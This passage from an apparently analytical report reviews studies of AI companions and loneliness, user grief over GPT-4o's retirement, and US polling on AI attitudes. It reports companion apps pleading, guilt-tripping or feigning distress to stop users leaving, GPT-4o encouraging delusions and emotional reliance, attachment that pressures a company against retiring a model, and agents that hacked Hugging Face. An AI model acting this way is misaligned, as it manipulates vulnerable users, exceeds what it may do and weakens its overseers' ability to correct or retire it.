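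Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the third week. But they did no better than anyone else on a separate questionnaire about their friendships and sense of belonging. They may have noticed a benefit too subtle for the questionnaire to detect, or they may have given Replika too much credit because they liked it. In the group that played word games, people who attributed human qualities to the games also tended to report larger social effects, so part of the pattern may come from how people answer surveys.

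Replika also did not prove especially hard to give up. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a survey four weeks after the trial, 14 in the Replika group had gone on using it, six of whom were still doing so at the time of the survey, while 40 in the games group had gone on playing. This suggests that few people who are paid to try a companion get hooked, but it is much weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

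In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano review, researchers encouraged 89 people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot for ten minutes a day. These participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they reported increasingly liking time with other people. Five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, but the result suggests that attachment is not always an early sign of it.

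### A chatbot against a stranger

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with another person, a more realistic source of company than a word game. The researchers assigned 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are lonely, to do one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student picked at random. Some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be as supportive as research on relationships recommends. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

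Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, while the chatbot, Sam, helped no more than the journal did. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the result surprised the researchers, who had expected Sam to help about as much as a random student.

De Freitas raises two doubts about the comparison. The paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, a chatbot with memory might have helped more. The meeting matters too, though the chance to spend time together in person is part of what makes human company valuable. For a university deciding whether to buy chatbots or introduce its students to one another, the trial made a fair comparison. It is less relevant to someone like Cheng, who had no stranger to text after work. For her,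 the more discouraging result is that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

The most widely repeated finding from the OpenAI and MIT research is that the heaviest users were also the loneliest. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the chatbot causes the loneliness or lonely people are more likely to seek it out.

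In an invented town of 100 people, 20 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, as do a tenth of the others. That makes 18 heavy users, ten of whom are lonely (56 per cent). Of the other 82 people, ten are lonely (12 per cent). Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

Now suppose the chatbot helps, and five of the ten lonely heavy users stop being lonely. Five of the 18 heavy users, or 28 per cent, would still be lonely, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else. A newspaper could report that heavy users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot had reduced loneliness among them.

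The randomised trial by Fang and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. It randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what about, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is therefore a correlation. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

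The year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries suggested that loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other. Dunigan Folk, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He was reluctant to call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could have driven both. He also suggested that chatbots might be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company, though his data also fit several other explanations.

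Experiments that change how much people use chatbots would give better evidence. Researchers could ask volunteers who talk to a chatbot every night to stop for a month, choosing at random who stops first. If those who stopped saw more of their friends and felt less lonely by the end, that would greatly strengthen the case that heavy use does harm. The case would be weaker if they were only miserable, although a month might be too short for old friendships to recover.

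### Relief that does not build up

Studies of loneliness disagree partly because researchers measured it at different times. De Freitas and his colleagues found that an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, about as well as a human stranger did and better than YouTube videos or journaling. People felt better mainly because they felt heard, and less because the program conversed well.

Li and colleagues found that over two weeks, a chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than a journal did. They did not measure how students felt right after each session, so their result is compatible with De Freitas's week-long experiment, in which each day's session brought relief but the relief did not accumulate. Such relief can be well worth having even if it does not lead to a lasting reduction in loneliness.

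The evidence for longer-lasting benefits has the same weaknesses as the evidence for harm. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness chatbot reported greater well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university. The comparison group got nothing, so some of the gain could have come from having a daily routine or expecting to feel better. Li and colleagues' study shows why the choice of comparison group matters, because a chatbot that seems helpful compared with no activity may not stand out when the other group writes one sentence a day in a journal.

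He also cites a survey in which 3 per cent of Replika users said that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The finding is serious, since even one such case would matter more than many pleasant evenings. But the survey had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts of what would otherwise have happened. A bereaved family's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death has the same limits, so a critic can't discount one as an anecdote and rely on the other.

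### Apps that plead with users to stay

Users of a companion app may also stay because it makes leaving unpleasant. De Freitas and two colleagues audited what companions write when a user says goodbye. All five major companion platforms that De Freitas discusses used emotional appeals. One companion wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described itself grabbing the user's wrist to stop him leaving. A sixth app in the audit, designed for well-being, made no such appeals.

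The researchers then tested these farewells in experiments with American adults. People who received a manipulative farewell stayed longer and wrote more messages, in some conditions up to 14 times as many as people who received a neutral one. The multiple is so large partly because people who have just said goodbye normally write almost nothing more. But participants also found these farewells more manipulative and were more inclined to give up the app.

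De Freitas attributes the appeals' success to two motives. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they want to comfort anyone who seems to need it. A companion that pleads or sulks appeals to the second, so a user who closes the app both loses a source of comfort and abandons something that appears to be suffering. He thinks this may also draw people away from their friends, because care they might have given a friend goes to the chatbot. He expects adolescents to be especially susceptible, as well as older people who have lost relatives or pets.

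De Freitas's explanation is still largely untested. In the experiments, curiosity and anger explained why people stayed better than enjoyment did, and neither is the same as concern for a distressed companion. But the participants had no long relationship with the chatbot, and concern may take time to develop. De Freitas proposes a good way to test it. If he is correct, making people more attached to a companion should make its guilt appeals more effective, and users who feel responsible for a companion should withdraw from other people more than users who only like talking to it.

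The case against the appeals holds whatever the answer, because they work only if a user stays after saying she wants to go to bed. A developer can respect her wishes without a theory of well-being. De Freitas would keep the constant availability and empathy that make companions comforting, and remove the guilt, the feigned distress and the pretense of grabbing the user's wrist. Users would still be free to be attached. But availability and validation can themselves encourage long use, so his distinction is clearer for farewells than for the rest of the conversation.

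### Kinds of user, and reliance that goes too far

Averages over all users can hide the fact that a chatbot helps some people and harms others. Sahandi and Banks therefore looked for groups of similar users in their survey, using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers. They grouped participants by how useful they found the AI, how enriching and coordinated the exchanges felt, how close they were to it and whether they thought it could feel.

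Users fell into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Usefulness and intimacy went together, so the same person might value a companion both for its help with a spreadsheet and for its company. Users could have deep companionship with an AI without believing that it had a mind.

People in the more intimate groups said their need for care, closeness and belonging was much better met, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Companions may meet an immediate need without changing the rest of a person's life. However, the difference in met needs was partly to be expected, because the analysis grouped people partly by how close they said they felt to their companion. And since everyone answered only once, the similar levels of loneliness could mean that companionship made no difference, or that lonelier people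 had formed closer bonds and become less lonely as a result.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of excessive emotional reliance in the conversations themselves. They call reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other support or reduces the user's ability to make their own decisions. They could not define it as research on decision aids does, by whether the person followed the machine when it was wrong, because comfort has no wrong answer to compare with. They listed 14 behaviours that may be signs of excessive reliance, and recorded harm separately to see how often it occurred alongside those behaviours.

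They applied the list to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI, Replika and another companion service. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, and 10.5 per cent showed evidence of harm to the user or the user's relationships. Only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages showed any of the behaviours, which makes the 63.2 per cent figure less alarming. If each message had that chance independently, 64 per cent of conversations with ten user messages would contain at least one of the behaviours.

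It is also hard to learn much about compulsion from these conversations, because it takes time to show, and half of the donors whose files had usable dates had sent records spanning about two and a half hours or less. The researchers also left out conversations that consisted only of role play, because a character's despair need not be the user's own. This was sensible, but some people may conduct their relationship with a companion largely through role play. Harm, such as losing touch with a sister, appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it.

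Even so, these results show why a company shouldn't act on a single sign. The percentages correspond to 72 conversations with a possible sign of over-reliance and 12 with evidence of harm. If a company sent a warning whenever one of the 14 behaviours appeared, five out of six warnings would go to people whose conversations showed no harm, even if all 12 harmful conversations were among the 72. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to behaviours that recur or occur together, and responding more strongly as they build up. Many false alarms could be acceptable under that policy if the first response were only a suggestion to ring a friend, but not if it cut off somebody's main source of comfort.

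## Users' grief when chatbots were changed or withdrawn, 2023–2026

Companies have cut people off from chatbots that comforted them several times, usually by changing or withdrawing the chatbot for everyone at once. In February 2023 the maker of Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay from its app. Italy's data protection authority, which later fined the company, had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Boles reports that some of them experienced the change as a romantic rejection.

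*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which Replika users interpreted the change as the death of their companion. It also describes Jaime Banks's research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Soulmate users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, depending partly on what they thought the companion was. Some thought of it as a personality that could move and tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought it could exist only within Soulmate and grieved for it as permanently lost.

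### GPT-4o's first removal, August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Many users were upset when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would watch how much people used the old model before deciding how long to keep it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going") (QbitAI 量子位, 2026).

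OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion. But *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that these relationships tended to begin unintentionally, while people were using a chatbot for something practical. This may be why an ordinary product launch by OpenAI led to the kind of protest Replika had faced.

Users also protested for more ordinary reasons, such as poor performance. Among the comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user reports crying all morning over a lost bond, while an English-speaking user complains that the new model reasons poorly and contradicts itself.

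### How the mood of two forums changed

Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared the two updates in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Boles describes. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

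The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the increases, but the percentages are shares of posts, not of users. Suppose a forum has 100 posts in the month before an update, 13 of them negative. If the next month has the same mix plus 40 more negative posts, the negative share rises to 38 per cent. Those 40 posts could come from 40 unhappy users, or from ten who each post four times. Contented users may not post, so the study can't show what share of Replika's or ChatGPT's users grieved.

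Of the posts about the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent of those concerning Replika and 15 per cent of those concerning ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these words are not diagnoses. Some of the writers may have been depressed before the update and relied on the chatbot for that reason. He suspects that both users' circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and the design of the apps contributed to the reactions, but forum posts are not enough to tell their effects apart.

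### What users said they had lost

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 per cent did both. Nearly 59 per cent fitted none of the study's ten categories.

People who had lost a companion often wrote about a particular character. One user mourned "Hugh", an AI friend, and regretted not getting to say goodbye. Another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. A third, who had a creative business, had treated the model as a partner and called its disappearance without notice a huge blow.

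Paying customers also objected to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai concludes that this loss of choice was a key reason private grievances became a protest about rights. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also used language about rights or consent, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. Grief was no more common in the posts that used such words than in the rest.

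But the evidence for a catalyst is weak. Only 31 posts used such strong words, so the 52 per cent amounts to 16 posts. In another 41 posts, users said more mildly that OpenAI had taken away a choice, and these posts were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. Users who write that a company "forced" something on them are also already close to complaining about consent. The posts show that people made the two complaints together, but not whether one led to the other.

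Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them following Wu's instructions. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its manner or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal substitute. A post could count under two reasons. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so they are a better guide to the campaigners' arguments than to the feelings of ordinary users.

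*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the campaign as a grief reaction, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai's and Wu's results make this contrast look too sharp, since a person can mourn a model and also be right that its replacement is worse at their work.

### The second removal, February 2026

In late September 2025, some users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model answered when they raised emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain in an October entry that the company was sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to models that handled them better. A distressed user who had chosen GPT-4o for its familiarity could therefore get replies from a model she didn't know, though a safer answer may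 well be worth that change. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

After restoring GPT-4o, Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In November 2025, OpenAI had still announced no date for removing it from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business and education customers could keep it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

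In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use.

### How many people are 0.1 per cent?

OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. If it counted everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, more than 400 million people in early 2025, then the 0.1 per cent who chose GPT-4o came to more than 400,000 people. If it counted everyone who used ChatGPT on a given day, the number is lower.

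A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. If each person who chose GPT-4o did so on only one day a week, with use spread evenly across the week, it would have seven times as many weekly users as daily users.

Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI offered it only to paying customers. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of users paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. According to a February petition, ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

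Even after generous corrections to the figure, the great majority of users were managing without GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim that few people would notice the withdrawal, though 400,000 is still a large number of people. The figure doesn't measure how much those people would lose.

### The campaign after the withdrawal

On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how GPT-4o had helped people in daily life. QbitAI reports that the main petition to keep the model in ChatGPT, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026.

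By then some campaigners no longer expected OpenAI to run GPT-4o. They wanted it to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable computers could run it. A petition for this in February attracted only 472 signatures. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation repeated the request and asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy of archiving retired models, and compared the request to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. According to QbitAI, OpenAI had not responded.

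BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to keep its weights private forever. The complaint is fair if the reason for the retirement is low demand, but weaker if the model is harmful, because a company can't correct or recall weights once it has published them. The coalition replied that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o low risk in 2024 for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. But those ratings don't cover the main worry about GPT-4o, which is its effect on the people who talk to it.

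### The case for withdrawing it

OpenAI gave no safety reason when it announced the withdrawal, though it could have. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was much more likely than GPT-5.4 to encourage delusions, and several lawsuits blame it for deaths. Wu notes that OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon, which was a poor way to persuade users who were describing its loss as a bereavement.

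Some people think the attachment itself is dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who warned that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This happened in August 2025, when protests led OpenAI to restore a model within days of removing it. If OpenAI had removed the model because of a serious flaw, the same protests would have pressured it to bring the flawed model back.

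The argument is weaker as an explanation of why people protested. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that the model's users called its removal from ChatGPT, due on 23 December, "painful" and considered its replacement inferior. People can dislike losing a tool they are used to, whether or not it has flattered them. The second withdrawal of GPT-4o also went ahead despite the protests, so attachment has made models harder, but not impossible, to retire.

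OpenAI's schedule is hard to understand if safety was the real reason. The company kept GPT-4o available for months after February to software developers, who could use it to build companion chatbots. OpenAI may have thought that most developers used it for other things, but it did not say so in its announcement.

### The case for a gradual end

Lai proposes that companies plan how such relationships end. They could offer archives, keep old models available for a time, or let users carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. One can support these measures without believing that the chatbot cares about its user, because she still stands to lose something she values and the company can make the loss less abrupt.

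Which of these would help depends on what users think they are losing. According to a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, distress depends less on the technical change than on how people interpret it. Many users distinguish their companion from the company and model behind it. A saved chat history might be enough for them, but it would not satisfy someone like Cheng Yu, who thinks a copy would not be Ai Rui. Many campaigners for GPT-4o seem to have felt the same way. In Wu's collection, only 2.3 per cent of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about switching to something else.

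There is little evidence that warning people reduces their grief. Negative posts increased more after Replika's sudden change than after the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance. But the Replika forum was also about openly intimate relationships, which could explain the difference. In February 2026 users had 15 days' warning, and Cheng Yu knew the date, but #keep4o posts still reached their highest level.

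Even so, notice may be worth giving because it lets people save their conversations, find other support and say goodbye. A company could test whether it has other benefits by giving a randomly chosen group three months' notice and everyone else one month, then asking both groups how they are some weeks after their access ends. But a slow withdrawal exposes people for longer to a model that may be harming them. Closing the model to new users first would reduce that risk but not remove it.

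### What developers changed

OpenAI says that the protests of August 2025 directly shaped its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis. The company also kept adjusting the default tone, making GPT-5.2 more conversational on 22 January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" on 10 February, three days before it withdrew GPT-4o. In announcing these changes, OpenAI did not report any test of whether they satisfied people who missed GPT-4o, or say whether more warmth makes the answers less accurate, as it did in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

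Notice periods have become longer, though not consistently.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Ends or ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o for developers | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
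| ChatGPT's older voice modes | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |

Supporters of the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) want ChatGPT's old voices to remain alongside the new ones.

OpenAI's written policy is to give developers at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It gave them about three months' notice for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and did not state a reason for the shorter period. The policy exists because businesses need time to test a replacement and adapt their software. Some people in Lai's study had also built their working routines around GPT-4o, but they used it through ChatGPT and got two weeks' notice.

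OpenAI has also tried to make attachment less likely. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even with users who see ChatGPT as a companion. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off. That month the company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and reported that an update had improved GPT-5's results. These tests score the model's replies and don't measure how dependent users become. Users who want affection from the model may also see the changes that improve its score as a further loss.

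Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in preserving old models. QbitAI reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights does not give users access to a retired model, but it makes restoring access possible. Anthropic also left Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, which is close to what the GPT-4o campaigners originally wanted. In its retirement interviews, Anthropic questions only the model. Wu argues that companies should also consider users' experience in these decisions.

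## Public worry and moral opposition to AI, 2021–2026

Some people campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, but many more would like AI to advance more slowly. In the United States, adults who are more concerned than excited about AI now outnumber those who are more excited than concerned by almost six to one.

That ratio comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has asked nearly the same question in six surveys since 2021. The question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

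| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. The national figure has hardly moved since, largely because changes in different age groups offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 from 2023 to 2026, but fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The margin of error is 1.8 points for the whole sample of 3,488 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The margins for single age groups are wider, but probably not wide enough to explain changes this large.

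Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about it was 34 per cent. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16 per cent in South Korea.

### What the question measures

Pew's question compares two feelings and doesn't measure the strength of either. Suppose a woman would have rated her excitement about AI at 6 out of 10 in 2021 and her concern at 5. If her excitement has since fallen to 3, she now counts as more concerned than excited, although she is no more worried than before. Falling excitement probably explains some of the change, because the share of Americans who are mainly excited has halved, from 18 to 9 per cent. The 37 per cent who feel both equally may include people who are torn and people who hardly care.

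"Concerned" can also describe a calm judgement. In 2026, 71 per cent of the adults Pew surveyed expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years. Someone can expect this without feeling afraid, especially if they have retired.

In early 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. Pan (2026), in *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*, reports that 31 per cent said it made them angry, up 9 points in a year. The share who felt hopeful fell from 27 to 18 per cent, and the share who felt excited from 36 to 22 per cent. Anxiety stayed at about 42 per cent. Anger, unlike fear, usually involves a belief that someone has done wrong. If these answers are accurate, young people's sense of being treated badly has changed more than their sense of danger.

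### Why people use what they resent

More than half of the young people in Gallup's survey used AI at least weekly, but this does not show that they approve of it. One reason they use it is that they expect to need it. Of those still at school, 52 per cent thought they would have to know how to use AI in higher education.

People may also benefit from AI themselves while thinking that it harms society as a whole. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A student might wish that nobody used AI to write essays but still use it herself, because her classmates do and her marks depend on how she compares with them.

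The surveys give less support to a third explanation, that people resent AI because they don't understand it or think it works badly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of adults now consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Fewer now think AI is worse than people at driving or giving medical advice. Yet the share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, and from 36 to 47 per cent among people under 30.

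Many people do not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Only 27 per cent of adults, and 20 per cent of those under 30, had at least some trust in them to do so. Among those under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. A better model would do little to win over people whose complaint is about who controls it.

### Polls after the agent incidents

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). The poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

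Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published ten days later, reports that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. It also found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about agents acting on their own. The incidents may have added to particular fears without changing many people's overall opinion.

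Headlines from such polls can make opinion look more changeable than it is, because the choice of answers differs.

| Source | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and half of them did, while almost everyone in the ABC poll took a side. Quinnipiac also asked about a different subject, people's own daily lives. Because the questions differ, the 18-point gap between the first and last rows does not reflect a real increase of that size.

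Most people with a preference want AI to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) puts the share who think it is moving too fast at 64 per cent, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but fear for jobs.

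### When an objection becomes moral

Some people would object to AI no matter how safe it became. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tried to find out how many. They first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that those about AI used moral language about as much as those about vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These results show how journalists wrote about AI, which may differ from what their readers thought.

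The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Opponents were a minority for every use, ranging from 6 to 44 per cent of participants. The researchers looked for three signs that an opponent's motive was moral:

- Consequence insensitivity means that she would still object however much good the use did and however little harm.
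- Quantity insensitivity means that she objects to a little of it as much as to a lot.
- Universalism means that she thinks it wrong everywhere, whatever people in other countries believe.

Most opponents showed these signs, although an early version of the paper found that most disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses it covered. Even if every opponent had been immovable, more than half of the participants would still have been open to each use. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, also calls the opponents a minority, "despite how loud they are", in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

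People who objected strongly to one use of AI also tended to object to the others. The researchers compared statistical models of the answers, and the best one used a single underlying attitude to AI (a "latent factor") rather than separate attitudes to art, law and companionship.

Participants' moral views also predicted their behaviour. Some participants returned 75 or 573 days after the survey for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. They used AI 42 per cent less for each standard deviation by which their moralization score was higher. The long gap rules out the possibility that people had invented a moral objection to excuse what they had just done, but not other causes, such as a lasting dislike of computers that both raised the score and reduced AI use.

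### Whether moral opposition is unreasonable

The early version of the paper interprets the single factor as evidence that the moral attitude comes first and people find reasons for it later. This seems to fit how opponents explain their views, since they mostly cite practical problems but say that solving those problems wouldn't change their minds. For example, someone might complain that AI uses too much water, then that it makes mistakes, then that it spoils the craft of writing, changing the objection each time somebody answers it.

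But a single factor shows only that the attitudes are correlated, and they would also be correlated if people had one general reason to object. Someone who believes that companies trained AI on writers' and artists' work without asking will object to AI-generated pictures, legal briefs and love letters alike. That person may also have several reasons, in which case answering the first would not address the others.

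The test of consequence insensitivity has a similar ambiguity. It asks people to imagine that AI has proved beneficial, but an opponent of AI may refuse to change her mind because she distrusts whoever would present the evidence, rather than because she holds a moral rule. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Holding to such a rule can be reasonable in any case. Most people would oppose convicting an innocent man even if it calmed a riot, and we don't usually call them irrational for ignoring the benefits. Weizenbaum likewise objected to computer judges even when their decisions were correct. A person who thinks this way and declines to use AI in a grading task is giving up a reward to keep to a principle.

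The researchers still have good reason to be wary of such convictions. Many people have been just as certain that homosexuality is wrong in itself, and their certainty did a great deal of harm. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what we know about AI and how people come to moralize things. The title of her *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) points to another harm, which is real if critics leave decisions to people who don't share their concerns. But her studies measured the critics and not the companies, so they can't show which side is less willing to listen.

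One way to tell a principle from a rationalisation is to remove the thing the person objects to. An illustrator who says that AI art is theft could be shown a program trained only on pictures whose makers agreed and were paid. If she withdraws her objection, it was about consent. If she still objects, she needs another reason, though she may well have one, such as the loss of her livelihood.

### Which uses people reject

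Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. They showed each of 589 Americans 12 uses from a list of 100. Participants marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Thanking an AI assistant was rated highest, at 6.01, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31.

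The researchers fitted an equation to the average answers for 99 uses, predicted the rating of the hundredth, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4 per cent of the variation in average ratings. For the 20 items about how people treat AI, a separate equation was

acceptability = 6.44 − 2.01R + 0.26B − 2.73D − 2.74U − 0.81A

where R, B, D, U and A are the shares of participants, from 0 to 1, who ticked risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and reducing accountability. Nobody called thanking an assistant risky, 60 per cent saw a benefit, 19 per cent found it unnatural and 1 per cent ticked each of the others. The equation gives 6.04, very close to the actual rating. It does less well for deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed", giving 4.20 when the actual rating was 4.75. People found the deletion more acceptable than their other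 answers implied, which is some way from how Replika and Soulmate users felt about losing theirs.

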